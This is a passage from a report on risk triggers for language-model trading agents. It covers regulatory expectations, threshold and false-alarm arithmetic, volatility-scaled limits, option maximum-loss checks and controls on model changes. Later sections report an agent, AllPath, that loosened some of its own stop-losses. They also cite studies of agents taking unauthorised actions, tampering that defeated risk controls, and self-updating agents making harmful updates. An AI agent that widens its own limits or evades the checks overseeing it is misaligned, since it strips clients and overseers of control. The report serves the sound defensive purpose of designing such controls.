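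The other route is to use a provider's algorithm. If users cannot see or replicate its logic, SEBI classes it as a black box. The provider must then register as a research analyst and re-register the algorithm whenever its logic changes. An agent built on a language model would probably count as a black box, and frequent model updates could mean frequent registrations. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reports that SEBI is preparing guidelines on AI in capital markets, so more specific rules may follow.

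### Choosing and testing a threshold

ESMA expects firms to work out their own thresholds, write down the method and support it with quantitative data. They should consider the type of trading, the instruments and venues, their appetite for risk and current market conditions, including volatility. They should also account for trading signals from generative AI, because it may give different answers to the same input. Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together.

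Past trading is the natural starting point for setting a threshold. Suppose a firm has records of 500 days on which an agent worked properly. If turnover exceeded 12% on ten of those days, a 12% trigger would have fired on 2% of them. Raising the threshold to the second-highest daily turnover would have cut this to one day in 500.

Estimates like this are weak when the record is short. Robinhood customers have been able to connect agents only since late May 2026, which is about 130 trading days. If a trigger fires on 2% of normal days, there is a 7% chance that it will not fire once in 130. A trigger that never fired in that period could therefore still produce about five false alarms a year. The record might also come entirely from a calm market, or include faulty days that nobody noticed.

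Firms should test controls before using them, after a major change to their software, and after any incident or market change that casts doubt on them. ESMA also counts a change to a threshold as a material change to the trading system, which requires a new test. A basic test is to send an order that the control should reject.

One of AllPath's strategies was meant to stop buying Nvidia stock once the holding reached 12% of the account. Its rule allowed purchases while the holding's weight was below 12, but the system recorded weights as decimals, so 12% was 0.12. The limit would have taken effect only at 1,200% of the account. AllPath's nightly review found the mistake, and a person approved the correction. One oversized test order would also have revealed it.

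ESMA expects firms to record how often a control fires and to use the figures when they review it. A trigger that has never fired may be well set, far too loose or broken, and firms can only find out which by testing it. RTS 6 requires a yearly review of the systems firms use to detect market manipulation, including how well these systems limit both false alarms and missed cases.

US examiners have found that some brokers set poor thresholds. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that some brokers' thresholds for detecting manipulation did not suit the securities or types of account they covered. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* says that some brokers subject to the US market access rule set unreasonable pre-trade capital and credit limits and did not document why they thought the limits were reasonable.

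### Why most pauses may be false alarms

Even an accurate trigger can be wrong most of the time if faults are rare. Suppose an agent has a fault on one day in 1,000. A trigger catches 95% of faults but also fires on 2% of normal days. In 100,000 days there would be:

- 100 days with a fault, of which the trigger catches 95
- 99,900 normal days, on 1,998 of which it also fires

That makes 2,093 pauses, of which 95 are for real faults, or about 1 in 22. The general formula is:

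Share of pauses that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of days with a fault, d is the share of faults the trigger catches, and f is the share of normal days on which it fires.

For one client, this would mean about five pauses a year and a real fault roughly once every four years. By the time a real fault occurs, the client may have cleared 20 false alarms and may assume the pause is another.

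The trigger could still be worth having, even with about 21 false pauses for every real one. If each false pause costs the client $900, as the delayed bond purchase did in the earlier example, the 21 together cost $18,900, or just under 4% of the account. The trigger saves the client money overall if stopping the real fault prevents a larger loss than that. A faulty agent could easily lose 4%, but a client who wants to avoid small mistakes would do better without this trigger.

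This result depends heavily on the assumed fault rate of one day in 1,000. If faults occurred on one day in 100, about a third of pauses would be responses to real faults. New agents may well have faults that often or more often. Zhang recorded six incidents during AllPath's seven and a half weeks of operation, although some were misleading displays rather than bad trades. RTS 6 already requires firms to consider how long they have traded by algorithm when they set risk limits. The same reasoning supports tighter triggers for a new agent, because each pause is more likely to be justified.

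Triggers based on size and loss caught none of AllPath's six incidents. The operator found three by hand, and other checks in the code dealt with the rest. In one incident, four strategies went unmonitored for days with their stop-losses switched off. No threshold on orders could have caught this, because the system had failed to act.

### Combined and graded triggers

Adding triggers can make false alarms more frequent. If each of the seven triggers in the first table fired on 2% of normal days, independently of the others, and any one of them could pause the agent, the agent would pause on 13% of normal days, or about 33 days a year.

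Requiring two triggers to fire together has the opposite effect. The table compares several rules, again assuming a fault on one day in 1,000. Each trigger catches 95% of faults and fires on 2% of normal days, except in the last row.

| Rule for pausing | Faults caught | Normal days with a pause | Pauses that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Either of two triggers | 99.8% | 4% | 2.5% |
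| Both triggers, with unrelated false alarms | 90% | 0.04% | 69% |
| Both triggers, with false alarms that often coincide | 90% | 0.5% | 15% |
| One trigger with a higher threshold | 60% | 0.1% | 38% |

The 69% in the third row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the two triggers' false alarms are independent. A sharp market fall can raise both losses and turnover on the same day, as the agent sells or rebalances. The fourth row assumes that when one trigger gives a false alarm, the other does too a quarter of the time, which lowers the share of pauses that are real to 15%.

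Pairing triggers works best when they measure different things. Daily loss and drawdown both follow the market, so using both adds little. An unusual number of orders combined with a loss larger than the portfolio would have suffered without the agent's trades is better evidence of a fault. But some faults, such as an order ten times larger than anything the mandate could need, should stop the agent on a single trigger, because waiting for a loss to confirm the error would allow the loss that the pause is meant to prevent.

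A graded trigger has two thresholds, with a milder response at the lower one. CME Group (2025), which runs several large US futures exchanges, uses this approach for message rates on one of its trading platforms. The platform rejects new messages when a participant passes the first threshold in a rolling window, and cuts the connection when the participant passes the second. ESMA's soft and hard blocks follow the same pattern, and ESMA adds that a series of soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading, even if the trader overrides each one.

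The last row of the table shows how a graded trigger could work. The lower threshold would still catch 95% of faults and fire about five times a year, but it would only demote the agent, so the client would have to approve its orders for a while. The higher threshold would stop all new orders, and would do so by mistake only about once in four years. However, about a third of faults would exceed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and stopping those would depend on the client noticing something wrong with the orders.

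Grading also solves the problem with the 5% cap. The broker could hold any order above 5% of the account for the client's approval and reject any above 15%. The client could then approve the $30,000 sale with one tap, while the broker would reject a $300,000 sale caused by an extra zero. A rolling turnover limit of 15% would catch an agent that got round the cap with smaller orders, but still allow the full 12% rebalance.

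## Adjusting triggers for volatility and asset class

Volatility is the standard deviation of an investment's returns, a measure of how far its price usually moves in a day. It differs so much between assets that no single percentage limit suits them all. A 3% loss in a day is ten standard deviations for a bond fund with a daily volatility of 0.3%, but one standard deviation for a crypto holding with a daily volatility of 3%.

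If returns followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), a 3% limit on the crypto holding would trip on about 16% of days, or about 58 times a year, since crypto trades every day. On the bond fund, the limit would practically never trip. A 3% loss there is ten standard deviations, which Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculate in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* should occur about once in 5 × 10²⁰ years. The bond fund could lose 2.9% in a day, almost ten times its usual move, without triggering a pause.

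### Scaling the limit

A scaled trigger pauses the agent when

Loss > k × σ × √h × account value

σ is the expected daily volatility, h is the number of days in the period, and k is the number of standard deviations the client will tolerate. The formula uses the square root of h because gains and losses on different days partly cancel out. With k = 3, the daily limit is 0.9% for the bond fund and 9% for the crypto holding. If returns were normally distributed, losses would exceed each limit on one day in 741. With k = 2, they would do so on one day in 44 (2.3%), close to the 2% false-alarm rate in the earlier examples.

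The next table applies both kinds of limit to real assets. The volatilities cover November 2017 to June 2026 and come from *Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk* (Ebadollahyvahed and Umeorah, 2026).

| Asset | Daily volatility | A 3% loss in standard deviations | Scaled limit (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bond fund | 0.43% | 7.0 | 1.3% |
| Gold | 1.09% | 2.8 | 3.3% |
| S&P 500 share index | 1.21% | 2.5 | 3.6% |
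| Bitcoin | 3.49% | 0.9 | 10.5% |
| XRP, another cryptocurrency | 5.58% | 0.5 | 16.7% |

A portfolio needs one more ingredient, the correlation between its holdings. Correlation (ρ) runs from −1, when two assets always move in opposite directions, to +1, when they move in step. The general formula is

σ² of the portfolio = sum over every pair i, j of wᵢ × wⱼ × ρᵢⱼ × σᵢ × σⱼ

where w is each holding's share of the account, and each asset also pairs with itself at a correlation of 1. For shares (s) and bonds (b) this becomes

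σ² = wₛ²σₛ² + w_b²σ_b² + 2 × wₛ × w_b × ρ × σₛ × σ_b

With the S&P 500 and Treasury figures above and a correlation of zero, the example client's 60/40 target has a daily volatility of 0.75%. At k = 3, the limit is 2.2% of the account, or about $11,200. A correlation of −0.3 lowers the limit to $10,400, and one of +0.5 raises it to $12,400. The earlier 3% limit is about four standard deviations of this account's daily returns.

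Correlation makes little difference here because shares account for most of the risk, but it matters far more when one position is meant to offset another. If an agent buys $100,000 of one share fund and sells short $100,000 of a similar one, each with a daily volatility of 1.2%, the pair's typical daily move is about $380 at a correlation of 0.95 but $1,200 at 0.5. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades and collect deposits called margin against losses, face the same problem. *Chapter VI Margins*, the UK rules on margin, lets them require less of it for offsetting positions only if the correlation has been reliable, holds up under stress and has an economic explanation.

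The weights should come from the mandate, not the agent's current holdings. If the agent moved the whole account into Bitcoin, a limit based on its holdings would rise from 2.2% to 10.5%, so breaching the mandate would loosen the limit. US rules on funds that use derivatives include a test that avoids this, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Rule 18f-4 Concerning Registered Funds' Use of Derivatives* (2020). The test caps a fund's value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss it should rarely exceed, at twice that of a reference portfolio. An alternative test caps value-at-risk at 20% of the fund's net assets.

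### What fat tails change

Market returns have fat tails, so they include more very large moves than a normal distribution would, and also more quiet days. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that 68% of outcomes in a normal distribution fall within one standard deviation of the average, but with fat tails the share rises to between 75% and 95%. If gains and losses are equally likely, the 3% limit on the crypto holding would therefore trip on 9 to 46 days a year, rather than 58.

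Limits set further out have the opposite problem. The table compares a normal distribution with a common fat-tailed distribution, the Student t with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same volatility.

| Standard deviations (k) | Normal: trips on one day in | Fat-tailed: trips on one day in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 44 | 42 |
| 3 | 741 | 151 |
| 4 | 31,560 | 416 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 13,800 |

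A client who chose k = 3 expecting a pause every two or three years could get one or two pauses a year. The bond fund's 3% limit is still almost useless because it would trip about once in 55 years.

Crypto does not clearly need a higher k than shares. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, is 3 for a normal distribution. *Asymmetric q-Gaussian Distributions from Tsallis Maximum Entropy* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 9.8 for daily Bitcoin returns and 22.5 for the Dow Jones share index, although another measure in that study ranks Bitcoin's tails as the heaviest. *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026) reports 26 for Bitcoin from 2019 to 2025. A few extreme days can dominate kurtosis, so it is a poor basis for fine adjustments to k.

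An error in the volatility estimate (σ) can matter more than the choice of distribution. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief blamed a hedge fund's losses on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd and colleagues calculate that a normal distribution would produce one such day in about 10¹³⁵ years. They add that fat tails do not make the explanation plausible, because such moves would still be far too unlikely even if their probability were many orders of magnitude higher. Goldman's volatility estimate was almost certainly far too low.

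### Whether limits should loosen in turbulent markets

If market volatility triples, the example account's daily volatility rises from 0.75% to 2.25%, and its scaled limit eventually rises from about $11,000 to $34,000. The main argument for a fixed limit is that a scaled limit is loosest when the market is most dangerous. But at that volatility a fixed 3% limit would trip on about 9% of days, even if returns were normally distributed, and might stop the agent from rebalancing when the portfolio most needed it.

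The scaled limit also moves late, because it relies on past prices. One common method, which *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) uses for gold futures, updates the estimate each day:

New σ² = θ × old σ² + (1 − θ) × (latest return)²

A higher θ gives more weight to older data, so the volatility estimate adjusts more slowly. With θ at 0.97, the example account's estimate has risen to only about 1.3% ten trading days after volatility triples. The limit is then about 4% of the account, which is less than two standard deviations of the market's actual moves, so it trips too often. Ten trading days after the market calms, the estimate is still around 2%, and the limit is too loose at nearly eight standard deviations.

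Using the account's own returns in this formula would also loosen the limit after a loss. A single 5% loss would raise the volatility estimate from 0.75% to 1.14% and the next morning's limit from 2.25% to 3.4%, so an agent that had just made a bad trade could lose more before reaching the limit. Using returns on the mandate's target portfolio avoids this, because the agent's mistakes do not affect them.

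Clearing houses have dealt with a similar trade-off for years. They raise margin when volatility rises, but a sudden demand for cash can push traders into selling. In an example from *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin* (Murphy, Vasios and Vause, 2016), peak margin on an unchanged portfolio was 2.3 times the lowest level over four years. The rules require clearing houses to use at least one of three remedies: a 25% buffer that they can run down under stress, a weight of at least 25% on data from stressed periods, or a minimum based on ten years of volatility. Murphy and colleagues found that all three help, but that they lead clearing houses to collect more margin than necessary in calm periods.

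These remedies do not transfer directly to a loss trigger. If a quarter of the data came from the turbulent period, the example account's limit would start at 3.9% instead of 2.25% and rise by a factor of 1.7 instead of three. A higher volatility estimate makes a clearing house safer, because the clearing house collects more margin, but it makes a loss trigger weaker. Stressed data would make more sense for deciding how large a position the agent may take.

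### Outer limits, smaller positions and stress scenarios

The simplest way to keep a scaled limit from loosening too far is to add a fixed outer limit. The agent would pause at the lower of the scaled limit and, say, 5% of the account. The scaled limit of 2.25% would still apply in calm markets, but in the turbulent market above, the agent would pause at a loss of $25,000 rather than $34,000. The outer limit should depend on how much the client can afford to lose, which does not change with the market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, describes a similar combination of fixed drawdown stops and position sizes that shrink as volatility rises.

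Shrinking positions as volatility rises removes the need to raise the loss limit. *Forecast-to-Fill* sets exposure to a target volatility divided by forecast volatility, up to a maximum of twice the account's value. If volatility triples, exposure falls to a third, and the account's expected daily move in dollars stays the same. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (2026) cites large studies in which similar rules reduced extreme losses across many asset classes, but warns that the volatility estimates they use are lagged and uncertain.

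The method is poorly suited to some mandates. The example client would have to sell two-thirds of the portfolio, about $333,000, in a falling market, despite having told the agent not to sell into a panic. The sale would also exceed the 15% turnover limit. The client could instead apply the rule only to new positions. The rule is also risky in calm markets, because halving the volatility estimate doubles the permitted exposure. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) shows that unusually quiet periods produce a long tail of very large positions under this rule. For a client who does not borrow, exposure should be capped at the value of the account.

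Agents do not reliably shrink their positions when volatility rises. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied 6,400 closed positions in crypto futures, most of them in paper accounts. They sorted the positions into six equal groups by market volatility. Volatility was almost six times higher in the most volatile group than in the calmest, but median leverage was five times the money at stake in every group. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. In a liquidation, the platform closes a position because the deposit behind it is nearly gone. Agents that stated how far the price was from liquidation before trading used the same leverage as those that did not, and suffered more liquidations. Code outside the model therefore needs to set position sizes.

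The same study offers some support for fixed limits. Giving every position an automatic exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved results by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. Widening the loss exits in the most volatile quarter of markets worsened results by 0.69 points, but the agents had not reduced their leverage there, so each wider exit meant a larger loss. The test does not show how wider limits would perform with smaller positions, and it covered only exits from single trades, not pauses of the whole agent.

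For market-wide halts, *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) argues for gradual, volatility-linked measures over one fixed threshold, but acknowledges that direct tests are still missing. For a client's agent, a limit that scales with volatility, set inside a fixed limit, is a reasonable default because it does not depend on which approach is better.

In a stress scenario, the broker applies a chosen shock to the current holdings and adds up the losses, so the result doesn't depend on recent volatility. If shares fall 20% and bonds 5%, the example client's target portfolio loses $70,000, or 14%. If the agent moves $100,000 from bonds into crypto and the scenario includes a 50% fall in crypto, the loss becomes $115,000, or 23%. A limit of 20% would block that trade before any loss occurred, even if crypto had been calm for months. However, somebody has to choose the shocks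 and may leave out the one that happens.

### Where a common threshold fails

**Shares.** A single share needs its own volatility estimate, because a broad index is calmer than most of the companies in it, whose moves partly cancel out. Even that estimate can miss predictable risks, such as quarterly results, if the recent data contains no results day. News also builds up while the market is closed. Ebadollahyvahed and Umeorah found that, since 2024, a one-standard-deviation rise in their measure of weekend crypto volatility has been associated with about 28% higher variance in the S&P 500 on Monday. Variance is volatility squared, so this would raise a 3.6% scaled limit to only about 4.1%. They found little sign of the link before 2024 and could not explain it.

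Many mutual funds set one price a day, after the market closes, and fill all of that day's orders at that price. A loss trigger that runs at noon still uses yesterday's price, so it cannot respond to the day's losses until the evening, after the day's orders have become final. The broker could estimate the loss from an exchange-traded fund with similar holdings and pause the agent before the order deadline.

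A thinly traded bond may go days without a trade, while its last price stays on the screen. Suppose a bond has a true daily volatility of 0.5% but its price updates only every fifth day. The price shows no change for four days, then five days' movement on the fifth. Measured volatility is still about 0.5%, but even with normally distributed returns, a 1.5% limit would trip on 1.8% of days, compared with 0.135% if the price updated daily, and it could not trip on the four days without an update. Some pricing services smooth their estimates instead, which makes the bond look safer than it is. In either case, the trigger should take account of the price's age. For example, it could send the agent's orders to a person for approval when the price is old.

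**Currencies.** Exchange rates can look calm because a central bank is holding them steady. For more than three years, the Swiss central bank kept the franc from rising past a set level against the euro, then stopped in January 2015. The euro plunged, and many retail investors with leveraged positions owed their providers very large sums, as Reed Smith's *What are CFDs and why have they caused concern?* (2018) recounts. A limit scaled to the previous months' volatility would have been tight, but when a price jumps past a limit there is no chance to trade at it, so only a smaller position beforehand would have reduced the loss.

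Contracts for difference are leveraged products that let a client bet on a price with a small deposit. In 2018 ESMA agreed leverage caps for retail clients based on the asset's volatility, and required providers to start closing a client's positions once the account fell to half the minimum deposit. The last column shows the price move that would use up half the deposit of a client trading at the cap.

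| Asset | Maximum leverage | Price move that triggers closure |
|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | 5% |
| Single shares | 5:1 | 10% |
| Crypto | 2:1 | 25% |

With 30:1 leverage, a currency move of 0.1% against the client would trip a 3% loss limit on the account. The leverage caps are stricter for crypto than volatility alone would suggest. Given the volatilities in the earlier table, the provider would start closing positions after an adverse move of about two standard deviations in a major share index, compared with seven in Bitcoin. A trigger for a leveraged account should measure losses against the client's own money and fire well before the provider starts closing positions.

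**Crypto** trades around the clock, so a "daily" loss depends on when the day starts, and a limit may trip while the client is asleep. Bitcoin's annual volatility of 66.6% assumes 365 trading days. Converting it to a daily figure using the US share market's 252 days gives 4.2% instead of 3.5%, which makes a limit based on it 20% too loose. New tokens have no price history from which to measure volatility. *Chapter VI Margins* requires clearing houses to make conservative assumptions in such cases, and an agent's position limits could likewise start very small.

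### Options and maximum loss

Order size is the wrong measure for options because it may be unrelated to how much the client can lose. With the put spread described earlier, with strikes of $100 and $95, the client collects $100 per contract and can lose at most $400. If the client sold the $100 put without buying the protective $95 put, and still collected $100, the maximum loss would be $9,900.

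A cap on order value treats these two trades alike. If the example client's broker limited each order to $25,000 and counted only the premium, it would allow 250 contracts of either. The spreads could lose $100,000 and the uncovered puts almost $2.5 million, unless the broker's margin rules stopped the order first. A $25,000 cap on maximum loss would allow 62 spreads but only two uncovered puts.

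The calculation is simple when all the options expire on the same day. Between strikes, the profit or loss at expiry changes in a straight line, so the worst result must occur at one of the strikes, at a share price of zero, or as the price rises without limit. For the spread, the broker needs to check three prices:

- At $100 or above, both puts expire worthless and the trader keeps $100.
- At $95, the trader loses $500 on the put sold and keeps the $100, a net loss of $400.
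- At zero, the trader loses $10,000 on one put, gains $9,500 on the other and keeps the $100, again a net loss of $400.

The broker should reject an order whose losses keep growing as the share price rises, such as selling a call without owning the shares, because the possible loss has no maximum.

Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems for trading options with language models, including the agent connections of eight brokers. Of the 22 that could place orders, only four calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it before the trade. Ten enforced a pre-trade limit of any kind outside the model. Thirteen of the 26 could make trades with unlimited potential loss. Four of those thirteen capped order size, which does not limit the loss on an uncovered call. The researchers scored public code and documents, so some brokers may have checks they do not describe. At least two of the four systems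 that limited maximum loss are barely used, with three stars or fewer on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Human approval alone does not solve this problem, because a client who sees an order that collects $100 may take it for a routine trade and has no easy way to notice that the protective put is missing. Wang and Saxena recommend that the confirmation show the broker's calculation of the maximum loss.

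They also want brokers to calculate the loss on each part of a spread separately, in case only one part fills or the protective option closes first. If applied strictly, this rule would ban every spread that involves selling a call, since that call alone has no maximum loss. The broker could instead require the agent to submit both parts as a single order that fills together or not at all. The broker would then run the check again whenever the agent tries to close one part.

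Maximum loss cannot replace a daily loss trigger, because an option can lose much of its value while the share price barely moves. An option's price depends partly on implied volatility, the future volatility that buyers and sellers are pricing in. Implied volatility often rises before a company's results and falls afterwards. In an example from the same study, a client buys a 30-day call at an implied volatility of 80%, which then drops to 25%. The client loses money unless the share price rises by more than 8.7%. A trigger scaled to the share's past volatility would miss this risk, so the broker needs to revalue the option and test how a fall in implied volatility would affect its price.

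## Triggers based on the agent's behaviour, data and instructions

An agent can break its mandate without tripping any limit on size or loss. Suppose the example client's agent moves $2,000 a week from the bond fund into crypto, spread over several tokens. Each order is 0.4% of the account, and weekly turnover is 0.8%. After 25 weeks the agent has put $50,000 into an asset the client never agreed to hold. If crypto rose over those months, the account is in profit and no loss trigger fires. Even a 20% limit on stress losses would allow the shift into crypto, because the shocks used earlier would now reduce the target portfolio's value by 18.5%.

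An agent can also fail by doing nothing. If its stop-losses are switched off in a rising market, there is no order to measure, and there is no loss until prices fall.

### Defining the triggers

The conditions below concern the agent and its information rather than the amount it trades. The responses are suggestions, not regulatory requirements.

| Trigger | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Order outside the mandate | The security is not on the client's list, or the trade pushes a holding out of its permitted range | Reject the order; demote the agent if it repeats the breach |
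| Stale price | Time now − time of the price > limit for that asset | Hold orders in that asset |
| Conflicting prices | Difference between two sources ÷ their average > limit | Hold orders in that asset |
| Unreadable output | Software cannot turn the model's reply into a complete, valid order | Send nothing and alert a person |
| Lost broker connection | The broker has not confirmed an order within a set time | Stop new orders until the agent's records match the broker's |
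| Changed model or tool | The version or settings differ from those a person approved | Demote the agent until it passes its tests |
| Self-written rule | A rule differs from the last version a person approved | Keep the old rule until a person approves the new one |

**Mandate breaches.** The range check should block only orders that move a holding further outside its range. If the client allows 55% to 65% in shares and the portfolio has drifted to 66%, the check should allow a $3,000 sale that brings it down to 65.4%, even though that is still outside the range.

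Some instructions are also stricter than others. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents, ranks its rules in three tiers. Breaking a hard system constraint cancels the agent's open orders and suspends its permission to trade, while ignoring a client's preference against excessive trading only lowers its score. An instruction such as "Don't sell into a panic" is a preference of this kind until someone defines it numerically.

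An agent trained to respect its mandate still needs a check. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) describes a portfolio program that was trained to follow six rules but broke them on 4.8% of days in new data, or about 12 trading days a year. Programs trained without the rules broke them on 96–98% of days.

**Data faults.** Suppose the agent's price feed freezes just before shares fall 20%. The agent still calculates that shares make up 66% of the account, and sells $30,000 of them to reach 60%. In reality the shares are worth $264,000 and make up 61% of the account, so the sale reduces them to 54%. ESMA lists warnings about old data feeds among the controls it expects, where relevant, even from firms that do not trade by algorithm. A second price source helps detect old prices that a feed has marked with a new time.

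AllPath, the personal trading agent described earlier, met both kinds of problem. Its nightly report for 8 October carried a warning that the position values might not include that day's close. Its chip stocks fell by 3% to 5% that day, and a drawdown trigger using those values could have missed the fall. Another time, a quote feed supplied a previous closing price that was not a valid number. In many programming languages, comparing anything with such a value returns "false", so a rule that depends on it may never fire. Zhang reports that AllPath's code caught the bad value.

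**Unreadable output.** An update can change the format of a model's replies. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which some newer Claude models wrapped their output in extra data or failed structured tasks. AllPath sends any analysis it cannot parse to a person, which is safer than guessing at the intended order.

If the connection drops after the agent sends an order, the order may still have reached the market. If the agent resends the $30,000 sale and both orders fill, the two sales will reduce shares to 54% of the account. The agent should check the first order's status with the broker before sending another.

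The broker's records should also settle any disagreement about what the account holds. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no study that compared an agent's books with broker or blockchain records after deliberately introducing faults. They describe an experiment, TradeTrap, in which tampering with an agent's stored information led to a 92% drawdown while its risk controls failed. A drawdown limit calculated from accurate broker records would have been triggered long before the drawdown reached 92%.

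### What AllPath's limits missed

Each AllPath strategy is a file with a status field, and the monitoring program checks only strategies marked as active. Four strategies were still marked as drafts, so they went unmonitored for days with their stop-losses off, although every screen displayed them normally. The operator found the mistake by hand. Order limits could not have caught it because there were no orders to check, and a loss limit would have triggered only after the missing stop-losses had lost money.

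Zhang added a permanent "not monitored" label to such strategies and a line showing when the monitor last ran. Both still depend on somebody looking at the screen. An automatic trigger could alert the client whenever any position that should have a stop-loss doesn't have one.

The system tried to trade options while the market was closed, and the broker's replies, which had no order numbers, used up five of AllPath's single-use rules. The operator noticed the replies in the log. The trades did not exist, so they had no size or loss to trigger a numerical limit. Zhang recommends treating such replies as failures and checking that conditions are right before any scheduled action. Comparing the log with the broker's list of orders every few minutes would catch a wider range of mistakes.

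In a third incident, AllPath displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade. The operator believed an order had filled at 16:27 on a Monday, when it filled at 9:34 the next morning. AllPath now shows the two times separately. A trigger that counts an unfilled order as a completed trade would likewise use an incorrect record of what the client owns.

### When a change should suspend the agent

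EU firms must retest a trading algorithm after every material change, and must record and approve each change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It lists six types of change but doesn't claim that the list is complete. The last column contains suggestions for how to treat an agent that updates often.

| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Suggested response |
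|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | Run the old version until the new one passes |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, slicing, routing | Run the old version until the new one passes |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Block only the new market |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic, alert triggers | Keep the old controls until a person approves the change |
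| External dependencies | New providers or data feeds, changed trading systems or access | Demote the agent if the change is already live |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine learning components | Run the old model if it is still available; otherwise demote |

Suspending the agent after every change would be impractical. In one period of about 25 trading days, AllPath applied 32 of its own revisions to its paper account. If each had required a pause, the agent would have spent much of that time waiting for its operator, who might well have started approving revisions without reading them. In most cases the tested version can keep trading while the firm tests its replacement. A pause makes sense when an untested change is already live and the firm cannot restore the tested version.

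Changes to an agent's underlying model often come from the model provider. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months and do not always announce updates to the ones they host. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose software that regularly checks with the provider which version is running. An agent can lose its validated status when the version changes, and it cannot run without that status.

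Pausing an agent when its model changes works only if the provider reports the change. In *Test Before You Deploy*, code from one Claude model passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model's name had not changed. The study suggests that the provider changed the model without announcing it, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain a single failure. Running a fixed set of test cases every morning would give better evidence of a change.

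Those tests need to examine what the agent does. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same instructions and memories, then put them under pressure to break workplace rules. Over 5,760 runs, every model gave responses promising to comply, but some swaps between models significantly changed how often the agent complied, while others made no measurable difference. The tasks were multiple-choice questions rather than trades, and the swaps were between different companies' models, so an update to one company's model may cause less change.

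*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of change between versions:

Drift = share of test cases in which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome here is a type of action, such as placing an order or asking a person. Suppose a firm replays 200 past situations and the old and new versions give different outcomes in 12, a drift of 6%. This is weak evidence that the new version behaves differently if two runs of the old version give different outcomes in 10 of the 200. Ren and colleagues report that leading models repeated their decisions on identical financial inputs only 50% to 96% of the time, so this background drift can be large. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) therefore recommends running the existing version more than once and writing down the pass mark before testing the new one. The firm should also compare order sizes, because a $30,000 sale and a $300,000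 sale count as the same outcome.

### Small changes and self-written rules

ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the example client has a stop-loss at $95 on 3,000 shares that trade at $100, and the agent lowers it by 1% every night. After 30 nights the stop-loss is at about $70, and the loss it allows has grown from $15,000 to about $89,000. A trigger with a 5% limit would never stop the agent if it compared each version with the previous night's, but it would stop the agent on the sixth night if it compared each version with the last one a person approved.

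AllPath's revisions did not drift steadily in this way. Of its nine changes to stop-loss trigger prices, four moved the trigger closer to the market price and five moved it further away. But those five show that the agent could loosen its own protection. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules it had added, though not necessarily because they were wrong.

AllPath prevents the agent from widening its own authority. Each strategy file has an authorisation field, which determines whether a rule only notifies the operator, waits for approval or trades automatically. The nightly review can rewrite a strategy's reasoning and rules, but the code rejects any revision that changes the authorisation or status field, so the agent cannot switch off monitoring of a strategy or give itself permission to trade automatically. The code also rejects a revision if the file has changed since the agent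 drafted it, so an old draft cannot overwrite a newer stop-loss.

Only a person can change the account-wide limits on order value and daily trades, but the stop-losses and the caps on individual holdings are ordinary rules that the agent can rewrite. An agent that can move a trigger can avoid the pause that the trigger is meant to cause, even if its reason for the change seems good. It would be better to let the agent tighten these rules by itself but require a person's approval to loosen them.

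Automatic checks on the quality of a revision are a weak substitute for that approval. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that update themselves, safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but also raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Advance tests of an update agreed with its later performance only about 56% of the time.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes giving the agent no standing authority. The agent proposes an order, and separate software checks it against the current mandate, policy version and approvals. If the order passes, the software issues a single-use permit for that exact order. If the software cannot verify something important, it refuses the order or asks a person. In tests with 36 unauthorised actions, this design accepted none, while a version that checked the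 rules in the agent's own software accepted 20. The tests show that the mechanism works but not how often it would be needed, because they used scripted cases with no live model, and the weaker version lacked some of the checks by design.

### Checking orders with Lean

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, to approve trades. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each proof. Compliance staff write a rule in English and an AI model translates it into Lean. When an agent proposes an order, the system treats "this order satisfies the rules" as a statement to prove, and blocks the order if the proof fails.

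Rashie claims that this provides "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" within microseconds. The microsecond figure comes from Amazon's tests of a different system, which controls access to software. The paper reports no trials with real or simulated orders. It identifies the translation from English as the main vulnerability and leaves measuring the error rate to a future trial.

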